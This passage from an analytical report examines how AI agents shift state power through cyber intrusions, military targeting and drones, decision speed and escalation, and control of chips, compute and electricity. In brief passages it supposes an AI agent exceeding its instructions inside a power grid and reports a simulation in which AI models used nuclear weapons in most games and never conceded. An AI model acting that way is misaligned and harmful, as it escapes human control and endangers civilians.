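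Monitoring gives defenders a second chance if patching fails. Today's agents move fast but generate a lot of detectable activity, and Meyers says in Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools* that organisations with round-the-clock monitoring can still detect and stop them. But defenders have to act quickly. In a notice described in Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*, the FBI warned that some attackers had gone from choosing a target to holding privileged access in under three hours. Roth points out that an alert may arrive in seconds while the decision to shut down an important system takes an hour. Letting defensive agents make that decision would remove the delay, but a false alarm could then shut down a hospital's records or a payment system.

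Agents probably help attackers more than defenders for now, because so many organisations run old software and patch it slowly. The advantage could shift towards defenders as they clear the backlog of unpatched flaws. How soon this happens will depend on whether new code, much of it written by AI, introduces flaws faster than defenders remove them.

States with modern networks and one authority to maintain them should do best. A central authority can update every ministry overnight, but when agencies run their own systems, each has to patch a flaw before attackers exploit it. In the United States, CISA can order federal civilian agencies to patch, but it can only urge most cities, states and private infrastructure companies to do so. Central control also means that one breach can affect many organizations. Microsoft linked a China-aligned group to an attack on a single cloud backup service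 that exposed more than 2,250 of the service's customers. Czechia took two national portals and its electronic identity service offline after an attack in late November.

A state with few computers to attack has less to lose from cyber conflict. North Korea, for example, can rent or download a capable model and send agents against rich countries, which have far more online to steal than it does. Cyber operations are therefore one of the few areas where agents could help a poor state more than its rivals. Its gains depend mainly on how well those rivals defend themselves and what it can do with what it steals.

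### How long the gains last

Access to a network gives a state only temporary power. Using a secret flaw risks revealing it, and defenders can then fix it everywhere. Stockpiled flaws lose value faster than stockpiled missiles, and defensive AI agents will speed up the loss. The side with the better AI model would have to keep finding new flaws to maintain its advantage.

Break-ins are also a poor way to coerce a government. A credible threat has to show the victim that the attacker has access, which helps the victim find and remove it. The victim also has to know who is making the threat and what they want, yet Canada named no attacker when it disclosed an AI-assisted break-in on 30 November, according to WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026). Canada restored its export permit system within three days of discovering the breach, and the European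 Commission, which detected a separate AI-assisted attack on 22 October, had most of the affected applications running again by 19 November. Governments are unlikely to give up territory or abandon an ally over losses like these.

The gains from espionage are hard to reverse, because a government cannot recover a secret by fixing the flaw that exposed it. Stolen designs can save a rival years of research, and stolen negotiating positions can help it in talks. Technology companies are a common target. CrowdStrike, which sells protection against such attacks, attributes more than 58 percent of state-sponsored targeted intrusions in that industry to groups linked to China. Governments are targets too. Unnamed American officials told The New York Times that Chinese-linked hackers were most likely behind AI-aided break-ins to networks used by the CIA and the FBI, according to an excerpt in Freedom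 Bunker's *China-Linked Hackers Suspected In Cyber Mayhem Of CIA, FBI Systems* (2026). One of the systems was an unclassified platform for intelligence analysis.

The most valuable espionage often depends on staying hidden, which today's agents do badly. Chinese state hackers kept access to one victim's systems from at least April 2024 to September 2025 by disguising their software as a normal part of the system (Infosecurity Magazine, *China-Linked Warp Panda Targets North American Firms in Espionage Campaign*). An agent sending a request every few seconds would have been much easier to notice. Until agents are trained to work slowly, they may be best at quick thefts from many places, with people still handling the few targets worth watching for years.

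States also break into power, water and transport networks so that they can disrupt them later, a practice known as pre-positioning. In February 2024 American agencies said that a Chinese group called Volt Typhoon had done this in the United States and had kept access to some victims for at least five years. AI agents could help a state establish footholds at many more sites and replace the ones it loses, but they could also help defenders find footholds. The risks are greater than in espionage, because an agent that exceeded its instructions inside a power grid could cause a blackout, and a government that discovers an intruder there cannot easily tell spying from preparation for an attack.

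Pre-positioning matters most in a short war. Suppose a country needs ten days to send reinforcements to an ally, and a cyberattack on its ports and railways adds another seven. Even if engineers repaired everything within a month, the reinforcements would arrive a week late.

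## Military operations and intelligence

In a war, AI agents can do staff work such as planning, logistics and intelligence analysis, advise commanders, and direct uncrewed weapons. This saves people's time and attention, but a force still needs munitions, vehicles, fuel and trained units to act on the results. Russia's war in Ukraine and the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 offer evidence of how much this helps. Much of the software used in both wars is narrower than these agents. For example, some programs recognise vehicles in drone video.

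### Staff work

The main American system is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 sources of data, including satellite images, drone video and intercepted signals, to mark possible targets and suggest a weapon for each. Anthropic's Claude is one of the language models inside it, according to sources in *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (Manson, 2026). About 20 people using Maven in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps reportedly match the targeting output of a 2,000-person cell from the Iraq war (Tom's Hardware, *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, 2026). A small state could train 20 such people far more easily than 2,000, though it would still need the satellites and drones that supply the data.

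American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war and more than 13,000 in 38 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. Frank Whitworth, the admiral who directs the agency that analyses American satellite images, says Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. At that rate, it could have listed 13,000 targets in 13 hours. Recommendations still need checking, so the comparison with the 38 days of strikes is rough, but finding targets was probably no longer the slowest step. By July, Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the region, had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

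Supplies are a harder problem. AI tools helped commanders manage munitions and spare parts during the war, according to Sky News Arabia's *مسؤول أميركي*. But Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in September that the department was not good at connecting its supply chains to procurement to prepare for a fight of 90, 120 or 180 days (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Better tracking would show commanders when missiles will run out, but replacing them would still depend on factory production.

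Fast staff work leaves less time for checking. If 20 people had to check 1,000 recommendations in an hour, they could spend 72 seconds on each. On the first day of the war, a strike hit a girls' school in the city of Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, but O'Connor cites media reports that outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI were to blame. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that AI can speed up existing errors if it simply copies existing military tasks, and that these errors often come from assumptions nobody challenges.

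Agents can also look for secrets. According to Sky News Arabia, Israel planned the killing of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, with the help of AI that analysed Iranian data and communications, which Israel had penetrated for years. Pruet and colleagues think that very capable AI might be able to infer roughly what a cabinet said about its war plans from other information, without any spying. Anne Neuberger, a former White House cyber official, warned them that enemies could find American forces from patterns in their operations. A military could protect itself by varying its routines, but this would make it somewhat less efficient.

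### Uncrewed weapons

The pilot of a small attack drone typically watches its camera feed and steers it by radio, so an enemy can defeat the drone by jamming the radio link. Software that recognises the target lets the drone finish its attack after the link fails, and lets a few people launch many drones. Ukraine can send hundreds of its Hornet drones towards an area more than 100 miles away and have AI guide them onto the Russian military targets they find, according to a weapons expert quoted in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026). Ukraine's defence ministry says the country's AI-guided strikes rose tenfold in 2026, according to Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says*.

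Russia uses similar software on some of its Geran and Molniya drones, but the software still makes many errors in recognising targets, according to the analyst Rob Lee in UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026). People therefore still choose where most drones look for targets. An expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warns that a drone flying 200 kilometres on its own could go wrong and threaten friendly forces or civilians.

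Ukraine's General Staff says its forces stopped 77 percent of Russia's jet-powered attack drones and 91 percent of slower types and decoys between 22 and 28 November, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*. On those figures, Russia had to launch about four jet drones, or eleven of the others, for each one that got through. AI agents that planned better routes might get more drones through, but Russia would still have to build thousands of them.

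Once software can do the flying, numbers may matter more than quality. A RAND report, Burdette (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, advises the American military to use AI in ways that exploit mass and deception. ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won* describes one of its calculations, in which 950 cheap drones defeat a smaller number of better ones. The model behind this dates from the First World War, and its usual form, known as Lanchester's square law, is:

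fighting strength = effectiveness of each drone × (number of drones)²

By this rule, 300 better drones would each have to be ten times as effective to match 950 cheap ones. The rule assumes that every drone can attack any opponent, which distance or crowded airspace may prevent. Still, without AI the larger force might need 950 pilots, while with AI the main limit is how many drones a country can build. That favours China, which leads in automated factories. The American budget for 2026 also puts most of its AI and autonomy money into machines, with $11.1 billion of the $13.4 billion going to uncrewed aircraft and vessels and $1.2 billion to supporting software, according to Tom's Hardware.

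### Advice to commanders

In June 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, launched Agent Network. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds", according to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The department says Agent Network does not select or strike targets on its own. Ukraine's SPECTR also analyses battlefield data, predicts Russian moves and proposes options, according to Adevărul's *Rusia folosește tot mai mult inteligența artificială în războiul cu drone*. The AI company Scale is working on Thunderforge, which would run thousands of simulations overnight to test a plan. Scale's *Securing America's Decision Advantage* (Tadross and Jonker, 2026) compares the benefit to making three chess moves for each one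 the opponent makes, but Scale sells these systems and offers no battlefield evidence for the comparison.

| System | Job | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Maven Smart System (United States) | Staff work | In combat use |
| Hornet drones (Ukraine) | Finding and striking targets | In combat use |
| Geran and Molniya drones with target recognition (Russia) | Finding and striking targets | In combat use, with many errors |
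| Agent Network (United States) | Advice to commanders | Launched in June, still in development |
| SPECTR (Ukraine) | Advice to commanders | Several units testing it |
| Thunderforge (United States) | Advice to commanders | In development |

The combat record so far covers finding and striking targets, and there is much less evidence about whether agents give good advice. Washington Technology's *Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) cites Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, who argues that language models do a fixed amount of computation per token and so must fail on sufficiently complex tasks. This objection is weaker against agents, which can take many steps and run other programs. A defence intelligence official in the same article raises a more practical worry, that governing all the department's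 agents will be nearly impossible.

China's programmes are harder to judge because its forces have not fought a major war since 1979. Its 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent" warfare as on the horizon, and a parade in Beijing in September 2025 included uncrewed aircraft and underwater vehicles, but a parade shows little about how well units can use a weapon. China's defence ministry has publicly warned against the unrestricted military use of AI, according to natoaktual.cz.

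### Seeing more moves ahead

Pruet and colleagues argue that better planning could shift military power suddenly. They define a planner's horizon as the number of decisions ahead that it can judge reliably, given its time, its computing power and the noise in its information. Some situations contain a trap, a move that looks good until the planner looks far enough ahead. A side with a longer horizon can set traps that its opponent cannot detect.

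Suppose a country called Blue keeps its supply depot beside its troops and is considering moving it to a port across a river. A bridge and a tunnel connect the port to the troops. Blue's enemy, Red, can close one crossing per move, and Blue cannot repair a crossing or move the depot back in time. The scores below show how good Blue's position looks at each stage, compared with 0 for leaving the depot where it is.

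| Moves ahead | What happens | Blue's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blue moves the depot to the port, where supplies arrive faster | +3 |
| 2 | Red destroys the bridge | +1 |
| 3 | Blue sends everything through the tunnel | +2 |
| 4 | Red blocks the tunnel, and Blue's troops run out of supplies | −10 |

If Blue looks one, two or three moves ahead, it sees a positive score and moves the depot, which loses its army. If it looks four moves ahead, it leaves the depot alone and saves its army. When Blue looks three moves ahead, Red needs to look only four moves ahead, and looking further would gain it nothing in this case.

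More computing power is one way to get that extra move. If each side has ten options at every turn, a planner that checks every sequence must examine 1,000 to look three moves ahead and 10,000 to look four. A country with ten times its rival's computing power would be able to plan one move further ahead, which is usually a modest gain but would be decisive here.

*On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2010) defines this idea exactly. A player falls into a level-*k* trap by making a move that lets the opponent force a win in *k* moves, counting both sides' moves. A full search *k* + 1 moves deep will find the trap beforehand. Red's win takes three moves (bridge, Blue's reply, tunnel), so Blue needs to search four moves deep. Extra computing does not help every search method equally. A sampling method, which concentrates on promising lines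 of play, still missed level-5 traps in chess after examining ten times as many positions as a full search needed.

Ramanujan and colleagues found shallow traps in roughly 12 percent of grandmaster chess positions 47 moves into the game, counting each side's moves separately, but considered them unlikely in Go. A chess player can lose the game through one piece, the king, while the result in Go depends on territory across the whole board. An army that relies on one port is somewhat like the chess player, and an army with many supply roads is more like the Go player. A state can therefore protect itself from many traps with spare routes and stocks, even if its AI is worse than its rival's.

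War is also less predictable than chess. If each of the three moves after Blue's mistake goes as Red expects 80 percent of the time, the trap works about 51 percent of the time. A ten-move trap would work only about 11 percent of the time. Red might still try the three-move trap, because if success gains 10 points and failure loses 2, the average gain is about 4 points. Pruet and colleagues expect AI to make such lopsided bets easier, so states might set more traps even if they don't intend to escalate.

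### Prepared defences and the limits of speed

The political scientist Alex Weisiger expects smaller gains from better planning. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), he argues that even a perfect intelligence would often lose, because competent opponents avoid being predictable. On the battlefield, AI might find the best route through prepared defences, but "the cheapest route would still be far from free." For example, if an attacker would lose between 200 and 400 tanks on each of ten routes, with an average of 300, perfect planning would save 100 tanks, but the attacker would still lose 200. Defenders who saw the attack coming could also reinforce that route.

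Weisiger's main historical example, Germany's conquest of France in 1940, partly supports both arguments. French and British generals sent forces into the Low Countries, which looked sensible until German forces came through the Ardennes behind them. This was a trap in Pruet and colleagues' sense, and it defeated a great power within weeks. But Weisiger points out that the Allies could have cut off the German army if they had understood the plan sooner. An AI might have found the same plan, but it would still have been risky. Planning depth probably matters most where an enemy can be lured into a bad position, and least where the enemy only has to hold a well-supplied line.

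Speed also has limits. Weisiger argues that every successful weapon becomes a priority target for the enemy and prompts countermeasures, such as the jamming and netting used against drones in Ukraine. An army that depended on AI would constantly need replacement weapons, so factory output would limit its operations. He expects advanced AI to make well-supplied defences even stronger and to widen the gap between modern militaries and those that don't adapt.

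He also doubts that battlefield success would bring political success, since the United States failed to impose its preferred governments on Afghanistan and Iraq for reasons other than a lack of military capacity. The Iran war so far fits this view. Cooper says American forces achieved their military objectives in under 40 days by degrading Iran's ability to threaten the region. But according to O'Connor, in late November Iran was still attacking American forces and few oil tankers were using the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". We cannot tell from the war how much AI contributed, because the United States would have had overwhelming superiority over Iran without it.

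### Absorbing the technology

The United States has adopted military AI quickly, which matters if, as Richard Danzig argues, AI's military effect depends mainly on how well forces absorb it. Maven had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 in September, according to Harper. More than 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for AI models, by May, according to Babel's *Пентагон уклав угоди з провідними компаніями ШІ*. Staff can also build their own agents there without writing code, according to the Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer*. The user figures don't show what people use these tools for, which could range from running a targeting cell to summarising an email.

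A January strategy memo from the Department of War (2026) calls for the newest models to reach the forces within 30 days of their public release. But security approval for a new system can take up to 18 months, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026), and the Pentagon is trying to shorten this. Computing is also a constraint, because the department cannot train a model on classified data in commercial data centres. It has asked Congress to fund government-owned ones. A country's total stock of chips therefore overstates what its military can use.

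Absorbing AI also means learning when not to trust it, and the American approach looks weaker here. According to the memo, "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has halved the staff of the office that oversees operational testing and closed a centre for protecting civilians, according to a Brennan Center report that SoylentNews (2026) quotes. Ukraine has far less money than the United States, but its units can see within days whether a drone's software works against real jamming, so wartime pressure can make up for some of a poorer state's disadvantage.

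### Faster decisions and escalation

Pruet and colleagues warn that faster decisions could undermine stability and set off escalation spirals. Suppose a government needs ten minutes to verify a warning of attack. If its rival needs an hour to prepare a strike, the government has time to check before responding. If the rival's agents cut that hour to five minutes, the government could lose aircraft on the ground while it checks. Each side then has a reason to act on an unverified warning, and knows that the other does too.

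Haste caused military disasters long before AI. In 1988, the overwhelmed crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Good software for sorting data might have helped that crew, but AI that also recommends attacks could increase the danger. NEWS.ru's *Пентагон вооружится искусственным интеллектом для сдерживания врагов* describes an experiment in which three AI models played 21 simulated conflicts. The models used nuclear weapons in the great majority of these conflicts and never made concessions, even when they were clearly losing. This is weak evidence about a real crisis, because models may behave differently in a game than when advising a government.

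Cooper says people will always decide what to shoot and when, and American defence law for 2026 treats the authority to launch weapons as a government function, but neither that assurance nor the law gives a commander more time to think. States can gain time by dispersing aircraft, hardening bases and keeping forces that could survive a first attack, because a government that can absorb one does not have to act on the first alarm.

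## Which states own the chips, electricity and data centres

Agents for factories, laboratories and armies run on the same kinds of chip, so the gains described so far go first to states with enough chips and enough electricity to power them. The United States has received about seven times as much AI compute as China since 2022, and most countries have almost none.

### How much each country has

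Many analysts still quote Epoch AI's estimate for May 2025, which gave the United States about three-quarters of the performance of the world's GPU clusters (groups of AI chips that work together) and China 15 percent. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a newer estimate of where new chips went, based on customs records and data on domestic production. Since 2022, 72 percent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself.

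The older estimate counted known clusters and the newer one counts chip deliveries, so comparing them does not show that China's share fell. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week* reports yearly figures from the newer data, which are better evidence of a trend. The United States received 60 to 63 percent of new compute each year from 2022 to 2024, 72 percent in 2025 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026. China received 18 percent of the chips over the whole period but less than 10 percent of the computing power, because its chips are weaker.

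The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China and about a quarter as many people, so it has nearly 30 times as much compute per person. The economic gain from agents depends on how many there are per worker, so the effect on growth could be more lopsided than the seven-to-one ratio suggests.

Analysts usually state total compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a model from 2022) that would have the same arithmetic speed. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the compute available to China at 4.6 million H100-equivalents, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives a world total of 17.1 million, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to add about 23 million this year. With those chips added, China's 4.6 million would be a little over a tenth of the world total, which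 fits the customs data.

The Chinese figures are still uncertain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its data on Chinese clusters as a lower bound because China discloses little. In April, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimated the total in two ways, by adding up every source of chips and by working back from what Chinese models need. Both methods gave about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but the article claims accuracy only to within a factor of ten.

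Most countries outside the United States and China have little computing power for AI. An Oxford study described in Mreža's *Globalna AI računalna središta* found that only 33 countries had data centres able to train or run AI, and only 24 had the kind of chips needed to train advanced models. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that in 2031 China will have about 15 percent of the world's compute, Europe 5 percent and the rest of the world outside the United States 11 percent, which would leave the United States with about 69 percent.

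### Located, owned and commanded

A country's share of AI compute depends on whether one counts the compute located there, the compute its firms own or the compute its government can command. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that many owners rent out their machines remotely, so a machine's users may be in another country.

A chip in a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, counts towards Malaysia's total and falls under American export law, but may do a Chinese company's work. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* reports that three Johor sites hold about 94 percent of the overseas compute that Epoch tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. One of the three belongs to Bridge Data Centres, which the American investment firm Bain Capital backs.

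In peacetime, access to chips matters most, because a rented chip runs an agent as well as an owned one. Their location matters more in a crisis. A government can take over a data centre on its territory or cut off its power, and foreign customers could lose access overnight. A rival state might also attack the data centre.

Less is known about how much compute governments could command in an emergency than about the other quantities. China has at least planned for this. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) describes a state programme to build a national computing network, which had 14 national supercomputing centres and 633 large data centres in 2023. That count includes ordinary data centres, which may have few AI chips.

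### The supply chain

Most companies that design AI chips do not make them. A designer sends its plans to a foundry, which uses lithography machines to print the circuits on silicon wafers. Another supplier provides high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. The finished chips then go into data centres, which need electricity and cooling.

| Link | Who holds it | China's position | How long it takes |
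|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | United States (Nvidia, Google, Amazon) | Huawei is three to four years behind until at least 2030 | About two years for a new generation |
| Lithography machines | Netherlands (ASML) | No advanced machines of its own until after 2030 | About 12 years from ASML's first advanced prototypes to mass production |
| Fabrication | Taiwan (TSMC) | SMIC, its main foundry, prints transistors half as densely | Four and a half years from announcement to production at TSMC's first advanced factory in Arizona |
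| HBM | South Korea (SK Hynix, Samsung) and the United States (Micron) | The memory maker CXMT has begun small-scale production | Several years; CXMT will still be expanding in 2030 |
| Electricity | Each country for itself | Added over eight times as much capacity as the United States in 2025 | A year or two for a solar farm, about ten for the newest American reactors |
| Data centres | United States far ahead | Huawei's Horinger site has 7% of the capacity of the largest American one | Often one to two years |

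A country that starts from nothing faces most of these delays one after another. China could build a data centre in a year or two, but a foundry to supply its chips needs lithography machines that China cannot yet make. ASML still sells China some older machines but not its most advanced ones. With older machines, SMIC has to print fine patterns in several passes, which is slower and spoils more chips. *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a CNAS estimate that 26 percent of SMIC's most advanced chips work, compared with 90 percent at TSMC. At those rates, SMIC would have to make about three and a half times as many chips as TSMC to get the same number of working ones.

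Memory is the tightest constraint for now. Epoch expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Huawei in 2028 and to get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. On those figures, Huawei would produce about 1 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. Even if it smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of HBM, it would reach only about 11 percent.

The United States also depends on other countries for part of the supply chain. TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, so a war or blockade around Taiwan would stop most new supply to American data centres. China would probably suffer more, since Epoch estimates that its economy is 2.7 times as exposed as America's to disruptions in semiconductor supply. But JPMorganChase counts control over critical parts of the supply chain among China's strengths. The best-known example is the refining of rare earths,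 a group of metals used in many advanced machines.

### How the export controls changed in 2026

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. It loosened the rules at the start of 2026 and tightened them again in November.

In January the Commerce Department began case-by-case reviews of applications to sell China Nvidia's H200, an older but still powerful chip. It had previously refused almost all such applications. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. China could receive no more than half as many chips as American customers, an independent tester in the United States had to check the chips, and those passing through the United States faced a 25 percent tariff. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remained off limits.

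Beijing then imposed its own restrictions on H200 imports to encourage companies to buy Chinese chips. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these older chips to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended in October. According to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*, the company stopped shipping them in November without giving a reason.

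On 16 November the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the controls to rented computing. Until then, a Chinese company that could not buy a Blackwell chip could often use one abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that gives a Chinese-owned company more than a set amount of computing. The threshold equals about 760 H100s, enough to run roughly 3,800 agents at once using the round numbers from the earlier worked example.

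The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and tightens the checks that foundries must make on Chinese chip designers. It formally rescinds the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a wider set of limits on chip exports that the Trump administration had already declined to enforce.

ChinaTalk points to several gaps in the rule. It does not currently cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company can still rent chips in Virginia. It also exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as software that picks the next video. BIS will decide how to read that exemption. The company that runs the two largest Johor sites gets 69 percent of its revenue from one short-video company, probably ByteDance.

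The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to tell companies that providing computing capacity was a service outside its rules, and that BIS had backed a bill to give it the power it now uses.

### What China smuggles, rents and makes

Smuggling supplied a large part of China's compute before 2026. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025, about a third of China's total compute, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch made one estimate from evidence of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and another from evidence of resale inside China. It reasoned that the two should roughly agree because every smuggled chip has to pass through both stages, and they largely did. Trade records are consistent with this. China recorded $3.8 billion of server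 imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of these exports.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips. On 1 December 2026 he testified to two House committees, and the Democrat Gregory Meeks said afterwards that Huang had acknowledged that some American AI chips had reached China, as WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) reports. The House Foreign Affairs Committee said instead that Huang refused to say whether he stood by his earlier denials, according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*. Huang maintains that Nvidia has obeyed the law.

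ChinaTalk estimates that China now rents about a fifth of its compute and a third of the compute suitable for training the most advanced models. That third is about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. The Institute for Progress put the figure at 1 million and, before the November rule, forecast that it would reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

China's chip production is growing from a low base. Epoch expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Nvidia will ship about 5.9 million, each far more powerful. Measured by computing power, Huawei's output comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. About a third of Huawei's 2026 chips depend on foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch expects it to use up the stockpile this year.

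These comparisons somewhat understate Huawei's usefulness for agents. Memory speed usually limits how fast a chip can generate text, and Huawei's Ascend 950DT has half the memory speed of Nvidia's B300, but only about a seventh of its arithmetic speed. At an assumed price of $20,000, against $40,000 for the B300, it gives the same memory speed per dollar. But Huawei will make only about 320,000 in 2026. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* also describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, which would lower each chip's output.

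### Whether the controls work

Supporters of chip export controls point to how far China's chip production lags. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, calculates that selling China three million Nvidia H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than its own factories could produce until 2028 or 2029. On Epoch's figures, those chips would equal more than three years of Huawei's output at this year's rate. Janet Egan and Michelle Nie, whose work CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) summarises, want stricter limits on chipmaking equipment because these affect what China can make for years, whereas chip controls affect what it can buy now.

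The November rule could widen the gap if BIS enforces it. In ChinaTalk's model, every 10 percentage points of China's rented compute that the rule stops would delay China's most advanced computing by a little over a month by the end of 2028. Stopping half would delay it by between five and six months. ChinaTalk doubts that enforcement will be strict, because a week after the rule President Trump pressured Nvidia's board into reinstating Huang, who had resigned during a scandal over chip diversion and suspected espionage.

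Huang is the best-known opponent of the controls, and his company, Nvidia, loses sales because of them. He argued in May 2025 that China would make its own chips anyway and that shielding Chinese firms from American competition only strengthens them (The Decoder, *Nvidia posts record sales, but China sanctions take a multibillion-dollar toll*). He made much the same case to Congress in December, according to Ozimek's *Key takeaways from Huang’s congressional testimony* (2026). CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* similarly argued that the Diffusion Rule's limits on sales to countries such as India and the Gulf states would push them towards a rival set of technologies led by China.

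The production figures so far do not support Huang's argument. Huawei's output has grown, but Epoch expects it to fall further behind Nvidia's through 2028. His argument might still hold over ten or twenty years, once Chinese firms have learned to make better machines. But lifting the controls now would probably not stop that learning, because Beijing has told new data-centre projects that receive state funds to use only domestic chips.

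A better objection is that the controls have not kept Chinese models far behind. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times China's training compute but leads by only about six and a half months in models, partly because Chinese developers train their models on the outputs of American ones. However, ChinaTalk notes that running a copied model for millions of users takes as many chips as running an original one. The controls therefore probably limit the number of agents China can run more than the quality of each agent.

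### Electricity

Heffernan, an investment commentator, expects energy to decide the contest. China added more than eight times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2025. Morgan Stanley expects American data centres to be about 49 gigawatts short of power by 2028, close to the 56 gigawatts of data-centre capacity that the research firm SemiAnalysis expects the United States to have by the end of 2026. Huawei already makes up for weak chips by linking more of them into each system, drawing on China's cheap and plentiful power.

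Chips limit China's computing capacity long before electricity does, so extra power stations do not help much. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia uses 170 megawatts to run 81,000 H100-equivalents, or about 2.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, all 4.6 million H100-equivalents available to China would need less than 10 gigawatts. Heffernan estimates that the Huawei chips made since 2025 can use no more than about a tenth of China's data-centre capacity.

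An electricity shortage could still decide the balance between states if it left American chips idle. American companies could respond by building data centres abroad, which would let them keep ownership of the chips but put the chips outside US territory. They could also generate power on site, though this adds to complaints from nearby residents.

On 3 November 2026, Americans voted against data centres in nearly every one of 41 local ballot measures in ten states, according to a CNBC count reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. *Revolting Against Data Centers* (Capital B, 2026) lists utility bills, water use and air pollution as the opponents' main reasons. A local vote usually blocks one site, and a developer can try another county, so the likely result is delay. But a year's delay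 is a serious setback when the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, as Stanford HAI reports.

### Private owners and the Pentagon

Companies own most of this capacity. According to Epoch AI, five American firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expected these five to spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026, against $102 billion for China's largest technology firms. The American figure is more than five times the Pentagon's 2025 budget for research, development and testing.

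The American government can stop these companies from supplying foreigners fairly easily. After officials raised concerns, Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent. BIS also returned applications from ByteDance and Alibaba to put 1.12 million H200 chips in South-East Asia. Making a company serve the government on the government's terms is harder, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows.

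Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks. The Pentagon demanded the right to "all lawful use" of Claude, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk on 3 March 2026, and the Pentagon ordered its removal from all defence systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using Anthropic's products in their defence work.

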